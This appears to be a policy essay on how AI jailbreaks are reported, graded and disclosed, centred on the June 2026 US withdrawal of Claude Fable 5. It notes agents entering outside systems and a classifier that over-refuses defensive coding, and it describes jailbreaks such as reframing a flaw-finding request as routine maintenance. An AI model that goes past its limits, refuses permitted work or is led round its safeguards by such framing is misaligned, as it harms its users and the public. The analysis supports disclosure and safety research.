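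The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they don't show that the three leading companies are equally good at receiving reports. Comparing them on that requires reading each company's policy.

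### How much secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest before the developer has fixed the flaw, because some dangerous people are looking for jailbreaks they can copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. A published method can also outlast the model it was written for, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek. A tester who publishes first and tells the developer later may therefore do harm.

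Publishing a flaw after it has been fixed is, in one respect, less risky for chatbots than for ordinary software. Millions of software customers may take months to install an update, and publication helps attackers find those who haven't. A chatbot runs on its developer's own servers, so a fix can reach every user at once.

In other respects the case for secrecy is stronger. The same jailbreak may still work on another company's chatbot, and nobody can fix model weights that people have already downloaded. A fix may also block the reported prompt but not the idea behind it, and then a detailed explanation would help attackers find a new version. These are good reasons to keep working prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, perhaps permanently.

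Keeping the recipe for a jailbreak from spreading doesn't require hiding that the jailbreak existed, which product it affected, how serious it was or how long the company took to fix it. A customer or legislator learns a lot from a statement that a company repaired a universal chemical weapons jailbreak after 40 days, while an attacker learns very little. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions go well beyond protecting the recipe. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

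The agreements may leave some people in danger. A jailbreak found in one company's chatbot often works on others, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn a second company. If they may not, the first company can fix its own product while its competitors' products remain exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information with each other. That agreement could solve the problem for those companies, but the public can't tell how much they use it.

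Secrecy also affects who is willing to help. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one said the subject interested them but the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away. But people who can't or won't sign still have jailbreaks, and some will post or sell them. Anthropic has written that researchers may turn to a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report.

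Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. These could still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. This seems right, though the time limit matters more than the exact wording. Without one, a company could delay publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

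### Who decides how serious a report is

A company that rates a report about its own product as serious may have to pay more for it, and loses the chance to advertise that its model withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a report one developer rates as most severe might hardly interest another. Differences between products could justify some of this variation, but outsiders cannot check while the criteria remain secret.

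Honest mistakes, like the one OpenAI's engineers made about its agent, may matter as much as bad motives. A researcher with only a written report and no government backing may never get the chance to prove a company's engineers wrong.

Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for hacking, which is an improvement on secret criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it and note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped to develop it. If several developers adopt the same scale, a researcher can at least argue that two companies have treated the same jailbreak differently. For other dangers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for a subject expert to apply. Under their proposal, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

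The last requirement is the most useful, because it reveals nothing about individual jailbreaks. Readers would probably trust a company's grading if it overruled experts in one case out of 50, but they would want to know why if it did so in 30.

Government officials also can't judge well how to respond to a jailbreak when they have only the finder's warning and the developer's reassurance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued on 26 June that the US government needs a predictable, institutionalised process for assessing the risk of a given jailbreak (CNAS, 2026).

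In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do most of this work. It would verify researchers' identities, receive reports all year, grade them with outside specialists, and tell every affected company and relevant government body at the same time. After a limited period for repair, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers support, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur in each model and how long repairs take.

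The proposal would address all three complaints, but it has two weaknesses. An organisation that developers pay for may be reluctant to embarrass them, so it would need funding that no single company could withdraw. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which criminals and intelligence agencies would want to steal. It could reduce this danger by deleting full prompts once every affected company has confirmed a repair, but that would make it harder to test later whether the repair had lasted.

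The proposal also comes from people who aren't neutral. FAR.AI tests models for developers and would be an obvious candidate to grade reports, and Barton-Cooper has personally been ignored. Their evidence is published policies and their own dealings with companies, not a count of how many reports succeed or fail. The policies are enough to show that channels are missing and that the agreements are restrictive. We don't know how often companies quietly fix what people tell them, partly because of the NDAs.

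### A report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One screenshot, which was redacted, showed clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

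This is one person's experience with one report, and a company can repair a flaw without answering the person who found it. But the report concerned one of the gravest dangers the company could face, and Barton-Cooper sent it with evidence through the official channel. Barton-Cooper would have known from even a short reply whether to send more details or try someone else. Nine months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5. These show that the broader weakness remained, though they don't prove that xAI ignored the email, because they were different jailbreaks on a newer model.

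Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents its model's risks, the record could later help victims prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. This would be risky, because the sender keeps a copy of the email and the automated reply shows that it arrived. Too few staff or a badly run inbox would explain the silence equally well.

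### Mindgard's findings on images

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, published findings about images and OpenAI's safeguards through the BBC in June 2026. OpenAI made a fix, but a later report described a way around it.

Publicity can get a company's attention when an email doesn't, and it tells users about a problem that a private report would keep from them. It also encourages a quick repair over a thorough one, because the company wants to tell reporters that it has fixed the problem, and blocking the exact requests in a news story may be enough for that. A second test some weeks later, with new wording, is a better guide to whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness. Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that AI products need more testing, but that interest doesn't affect whether a repair works.

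### A complaint about Anthropic

The most recent dispute concerns Inception, one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's advisory of April 2025. An article dated 5 December on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, *Anthropic* (2026), reports a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not answered emails about a jailbreak it had earlier marked as "resolved". The article links to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar's own account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the news aggregator AInauten, that account describes weaknesses in nearly all the major models and calls for slower deployment and much more safety research.

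A researcher found seven ways to jailbreak language models into giving instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the researcher retried one of the jailbreaks, Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked.

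If this is accurate, a jailbreak that CERT/CC had described publicly about 19 months earlier worked on a product from one of the best-defended companies. That would be more embarrassing than a new jailbreak, because known prompts are the easiest to block. It would also be somewhat surprising, because old disguises almost never worked in Franco's test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But Franco tested particular models and disguises, and a jailbreak based on fiction is a different kind of attack.

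"Resolved" could also mean several things. Anthropic may have blocked Inception on the models it sold at the time and lost the protection when it trained a new one. It may have blocked the most dangerous answers but decided that instructions for petrol bombs, which are easy to find elsewhere, didn't justify more work. Or it may have closed the report without fixing anything. The first would be a failure to test old jailbreaks against new models, the second a disagreement about severity, and the third a false statement to the person who reported the flaw. The researcher's account doesn't establish which happened.

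iGuRu.gr also reports that the researcher connected the unanswered emails with incidents in which Claude agents entered outside computer systems. The connection is weak, because an agent that breaks into a system during its work may do so without anyone having jailbroken it. A company could handle one problem well and the other badly.

Anyone with the original prompts could check the central claim by running them many times on each current Claude model, alongside the same requests without a jailbreak. The researcher could give the prompts to CERT/CC, which already knows the case and has no stake in the outcome. If the prompts still work, CERT/CC could revise its advisory to say so, and customers would learn this from someone other than the researcher or Anthropic.

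## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Most jailbreak reports lead to a repair at best. In June 2026, one led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide three days after releasing it. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

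### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, which had fewer safeguards. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The two had also quarrelled over the earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed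 AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy's call with the White House had been arranged to discuss something else. In that account, the government learned of the jailbreak by chance. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a source who says Amazon was answering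 a request for feedback, which would mean the government had asked a competitor to help review the model.

On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow, but Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were not persuaded. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Its older models stayed available.

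### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report remained private during the dispute. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, to whom Anthropic gave a copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into programs that tested the repairs.

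Anthropic's first description left out what seems to have worried Amazon most. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on this ability to write "proofs of concept".

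The test scripts Moussouris refers to seem to be the same kind of output, and both descriptions can be accurate. A program that checks a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, so it also demonstrates the flaw when run against an unrepaired copy of the software. Such a demonstration can be anything from a harmless crash to a nearly finished attack, and the public doesn't know where in that range this one fell.

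This was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 had refused the plain request. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass, arguing that defenders need this kind of help, but her objection is to where Anthropic had set the limit.

Anthropic's argument about severity is stronger. It tested other models on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker essentially no help beyond what other models could provide.

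Finding known and planted flaws doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked, because weaker models can often find them too. It would have been more informative to test the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't describe such a test.

### The government's case

The government did not publish its order or explain its reasons in any detail. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited export regulations but, as Gizmodo notes, did not mention cybersecurity or the contact with Jassy. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasoning comes from anonymous officials and posts on X by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

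Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had proof. They called the export controls a last resort. The NSA has the expertise to judge such a report, so its assessment would be important evidence, but outsiders can't tell what it concluded or how carefully it examined the findings.

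The government had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from weaker models that could do the same tasks. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A flaw in the safeguards might give users access to far more than one report demonstrated. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration before release.

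Evidence also came from a team with no stake in Anthropic's business. On the day of the release, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. This is more worrying than anything in the public descriptions of Amazon's report. But the team's testers are among the most skilled in the world, their method was not yet universal, and Anthropic had already disclosed the result in its system card. It is unclear whether the result influenced the order.

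Two other claims, if true, would make the government's case much stronger. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Axios reports only that at least five other companies had called officials, and neither outlet names these companies or describes what they found. Semafor, as cited by Nolan, reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

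### Who refused what

Officials blamed the order partly on Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Axios, Fox Business, and Cai and Haslett report that people on the company's side remember that Friday very differently.

| Point in dispute | Government officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
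|---|---|---|
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request |
| The warning | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate | The first call gave a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| The response | Anthropic brushed off the concerns and refused to act | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |

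Both sides may be describing the same calls honestly. If officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and Amodei replied that the bypass was too minor to justify it, the officials heard a refusal and Amodei thought he was correcting a mistake. A written record of what the government asked for and when could settle some of the dispute, but neither side has published one.

### Anthropic's reply and the security experts

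Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. This is right if safeguards must be impossible to bypass, and press accounts suggest that officials did at one point demand this. No developer could have met that demand. But the officials who spoke to Axios had in mind a narrower standard that applied only to models as capable as Mythos. Under that standard, most releases could have continued, though the most capable new models could still have been withdrawn whenever someone found a minor jailbreak.

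Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they consider Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also complained that Fable 5 was already refusing basic defensive work. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

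The signatories know a great deal about how defenders use these tools, and their warning about the harm to defenders doesn't depend on the details of Amazon's report. Their judgement of the jailbreak itself is weaker evidence, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report when they signed. Moussouris had read it, and she has advised the government on export controls and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and no outside expert chosen by the government or Amazon has published a second review. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing, which describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

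Amazon has said very little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon competes with Anthropic but has also invested at least $13 billion in it, so Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy's remark about all frontier models also suggests a general worry rather than a campaign against one rival. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

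### The terms of the return

The talks in Washington had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, exempting a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

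Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained an additional safety classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The percentage doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique.

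It isn't clear how much this repair protects anyone. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same results from the weaker model. The new classifier helps only if the technique would also have worked on tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. The government worried that it might, but Anthropic says there was no sign of this.

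Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, adding to an already wide safety margin. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and after the model returned, complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while flaws in the world's software remain unfixed.

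Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the decision to take the model off the market. But Anthropic only summarizes CAISI's view and doesn't include the tests behind it, and strong safeguards can still have a weakness that officials consider dangerous.

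Anthropic made three commitments in return for the withdrawal of the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists them from Lutnick's letter: looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

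Anthropic's announcement is more specific. The company promised to:

- give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let it test the safeguards built in response;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

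It also began drafting its jailbreak severity scale. Early access could be the most valuable of these promises, because it would let the government raise objections before millions of people depend on a model. But Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that didn't prevent the crisis. Access will help only if both sides also agree beforehand on what kinds of findings should delay a release.

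### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

However, using a chatbot may not count as an export. A user in Paris sends a prompt and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which implies that existing law doesn't cover it. The order also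 applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans, although the rule about military intelligence concerns particular countries.

The Commerce Department could reply that access to the model lets a rival copy it by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

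However, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face. The weights fit the definition of technology fairly well, and so might particular answers that help someone build a cyber weapon. These arguments would support restrictions on employees who handle the weights, or on dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which was the point in dispute. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

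### Proportion and speed

The best defence of the order is that it was cautious. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's reasoning for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits afterwards. A company can recover from a few weeks without its best model, but the spread of a weapon can't be reversed. Waiting until Monday could have seemed reckless to an official who had just heard from Amazon and several other companies and believed that foreign hackers might already be using the jailbreak.

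This defence became weaker the longer the order stayed in force. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's report described. Government testers with the report could have checked this in a few days, and if it was true, the government could have let Fable 5 return while Anthropic worked on the classifier. The controls lasted 18 days. The government may have spent that time investigating more serious possibilities, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

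The order was also very broad for a dispute about hacking. Most people used Fable 5 for other things, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model for a week and left everything else running. Officials say they tried persuasion first. Anthropic says the request was to take down the whole model within 90 minutes, so it isn't clear that anyone seriously discussed a smaller step.

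CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a standing process that would have helped here. Government experts would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. The process need not be slow if the experts and procedures are in place beforehand. It would also give people who find jailbreaks a place to report them, since most researchers can't call a cabinet secretary.

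### Equal treatment

The order applied to one company. It did not affect OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs software flaws. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. From what is publicly known, that was a broader failure than the one Amazon found, but no export order followed. The government says only Mythos-level models cross the threshold. The distinction is reasonable, but the government announced it through an anonymous official after acting on it, and hasn't explained how it measures a model's level.

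Critics suspected that the order stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some restrictions on frontier models may be justified, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind this one. Sacks denied any connection with the dispute. Some evidence supports him, since OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. But that request came before launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

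Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic could therefore object to how the government used its power without objecting to the power itself. The withdrawal letter did little to meet that objection, since its terms bind only Anthropic. Another developer whose model reaches the level of Mythos still can't look up which jailbreaks would make it lose its licence to sell abroad, or how long it would have to fix one.

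## From a published jailbreak to a developer's responsibility

A published jailbreak is a fact about a product. It takes an argument to get from there to the claim that the developer did something wrong, and critics usually leave most of that argument unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone got past the safeguards on the product people actually use.
2. Other people could do the same.
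3. The answers would give real help to someone who means harm.
4. The developer could have prevented this at reasonable cost.
5. Therefore the developer fell short of a standard it should meet.

The conclusion also relies on the moral assumption that developers ought to prevent serious harm when the burden of doing so is reasonable. Few people would reject this in general terms. The disputes are about the four factual claims, and a test can strongly support one of them without providing any evidence for another.

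### The product and the test

Developers often reply that a tester attacked something other than what their customers use. FAR.AI, for instance, sent its requests through each company's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, rather than through the chatbot apps. An app may have filters that the API lacks.

This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the companies sell API access to the public, including attackers. But we can't infer from an API result how well the app would have resisted the same attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, since safeguards can differ between platforms and types of customer. GAO's investigators avoided the problem by using ordinary accounts.

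Companies also reply that they have since replaced the tested model. That may be a good reason not to demand another repair, but it is irrelevant to whether they took enough care while people were using the old one.

### Whether others could repeat it

A chatbot's answers vary, so a single successful jailbreak could be luck. Outsiders can't easily check, because responsible testers keep their prompts secret. Published prompts also stop working, so a developer can often say truthfully that a jailbreak no longer works. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI adapted the methods it found online instead of copying them, because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks.

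The idea behind a jailbreak tends to outlast its wording. In July 2026, a month after its findings about OpenAI's image safeguards were published, Mindgard reported that a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also got Grok to make sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes the prompt, which its reporter reviewed, as relatively simple. Futurism reports that an earlier technique worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude 3.7. When one idea works on several companies' products, its success is unlikely to be luck.

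Testers can also let others check their work without publishing all of it. FAR.AI removed the dangerous details from its public report and offers the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Customers and most journalists still can't check the work themselves, but they can rely on one of these groups instead of on FAR.AI alone.

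### Whether the answers would help

A developer can accept that its chatbot gave a dangerous answer but argue that this made no difference because the attacker could have got the same answer from another company's chatbot. Suppose two companies sell equally capable chatbots with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its failure changed nothing, because the other chatbot was available. If this is a good excuse, neither company is responsible for dangerous help that both chatbots give.

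If attackers would find it much harder to get help once every developer met the same standard, each company that falls short is contributing to the problem, even if no company could solve it alone. A developer has a much better excuse when attackers could turn instead to a textbook or a free hacking tool, because stricter chatbots would not take those away.

Katie Moussouris objected in the Fable 5 case that blocking this kind of help makes the model less useful to defenders. Her objection is convincing for code repair, which programmers do every day, but much less convincing for nerve agents, since hardly any honest user needs to make them.

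Many requests could have either a harmful or a legitimate use. The outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical questions mostly agreed that those about biology, nuclear material and hacking had little or no legitimate use, but they agreed less about chemistry and explosives. A developer accused of giving dangerous help with chemistry or explosives can therefore more easily argue that it was serving honest customers.

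### "Peers already do it" and "no model is fully robust"

The claim that the developer could have prevented the jailbreak causes the most confusion, because each side can say something true about it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI points out that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already have defences against, and concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Anthropic said in its statement on the Fable 5 order that perfect resistance is probably not currently possible for any company. AI Village agrees in *On Fable and Export Controls*, calling jailbreaks a fundamental limitation of language models. AI Village has run two public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and has no obvious reason to make excuses for developers.

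These statements are consistent because they respond to different demands. Someone who blames a developer for any jailbreak at all is demanding perfection. The nearest thing in law is strict liability, which makes a person pay for harm however careful they were. It may be a sensible way to decide who should pay for an accident, but it doesn't show that anyone was at fault.

The usual legal standard is reasonable care. Lawfare, a site about law and security, explains that a jury normally decides what a reasonably prudent person would have done. One way to make this more precise, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions while noting that it is contested, is to call a developer negligent if it left out a precaution when

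B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so a developer should pay for it if it costs $2 million but not if it costs $50 million. The cost includes false refusals as well as computing.

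Nobody knows P well enough to do this calculation for a chatbot. This is partly why it helps to look at what other companies do, since a precaution that two competitors have already taken is probably affordable.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes the best-known case on this point, the 1932 decision in *The T.J. Hooper*. The case concerned tugboats that had no radio receivers and so missed warnings of a storm. Some crews carried radios at the time, but this was not the industry's custom. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

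Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look rather like the tugs without radios, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been using layered safeguards for about a year when FAR.AI ran its test. But the decision could also count against Anthropic and OpenAI, because if following common practice is no defence, being among the best may not be one either when a cheap further precaution is available.

There are two good replies to the argument that "peers already do it". First, the peers' safeguards may burden honest users too much, and FAR.AI didn't measure that burden. Second, FAR.AI published its standard at the end of July 2026, after all the models it tested had gone on sale, so their developers couldn't have followed it. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts distinguish between what an industry knew and expected at the time and what was technically feasible. A later standard is usually better evidence of what was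 feasible than of what the industry knew and expected.

Hurwitz and Lu also surveyed reported cases about other technologies and found that complying with a standard was almost never conclusive and that failing to comply was rarely enough by itself. Their sample was fairly small, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT to help research and write the article. Their conclusion still seems sensible for jailbreaks. Passing or failing FAR.AI's test should count for or against a developer, but someone still has to look at the particular harm and what would have prevented it.

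*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give standards much more weight by protecting developers that take part in an approved scheme from negligence claims and similar lawsuits over their users' misuse. Under a milder version, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This seems safer while the standards are so new. If a standard leaves out adaptive attacks, as FAR.AI's does, full protection would leave people injured through such an attack with no claim against the developer, even if it could easily have stopped the attack.

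### The attacker's share of the blame

Even if all four claims are true, a developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. Lawyers call this defence *novus actus interveniens*, meaning a new act that breaks the chain of causation between one person's conduct and the injury. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer using it would have to prove who the user was and that the user had jailbroken the model. It might also have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient, which again raises the question of what it could have prevented.

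The defence is weak as a moral argument. Safeguards exist to stop people who are trying to misuse a model, so an attempt at misuse can hardly be an unexpected interruption. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The attacker is more to blame than the developer, but that doesn't clear the developer.

### When testers find nothing

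Developers often announce that testers found no universal jailbreak. How much this shows depends on how likely the testers were to find one if it existed. Suppose half of all models have a universal jailbreak that takes little effort to develop, and a test finds it 90% of the time when it exists. Finding none then lowers the chance that a particular model has one from 50% to about 9%. If the test finds it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%. Testers have reached different results on GPT-5.5, in which the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak and FAR.AI's toolkit found none.

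A clean result means even less if the developer has tuned its safeguards to the test. FAR.AI says its method could generate millions of attacks that developers could use to improve their safeguards. Using them would probably make models safer, but a model trained on these attacks may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble them, as Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play.

Testers can use the attacks that FAR.AI has withheld to detect such tuning. If the published and withheld attacks were about equally hard for earlier models to block, but a new model blocks nearly all the published ones and far fewer of the withheld ones, its developer has probably tuned its safeguards to the published attacks. The check works only while the withheld attacks stay secret, so testers have to keep inventing new ones.

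### The persuasion test, before and after

Testers usually justify publishing jailbreaks by saying that it makes developers improve. A test that FAR.AI ran in 2025 and repeated in February 2026 is one of the few chances to check this.

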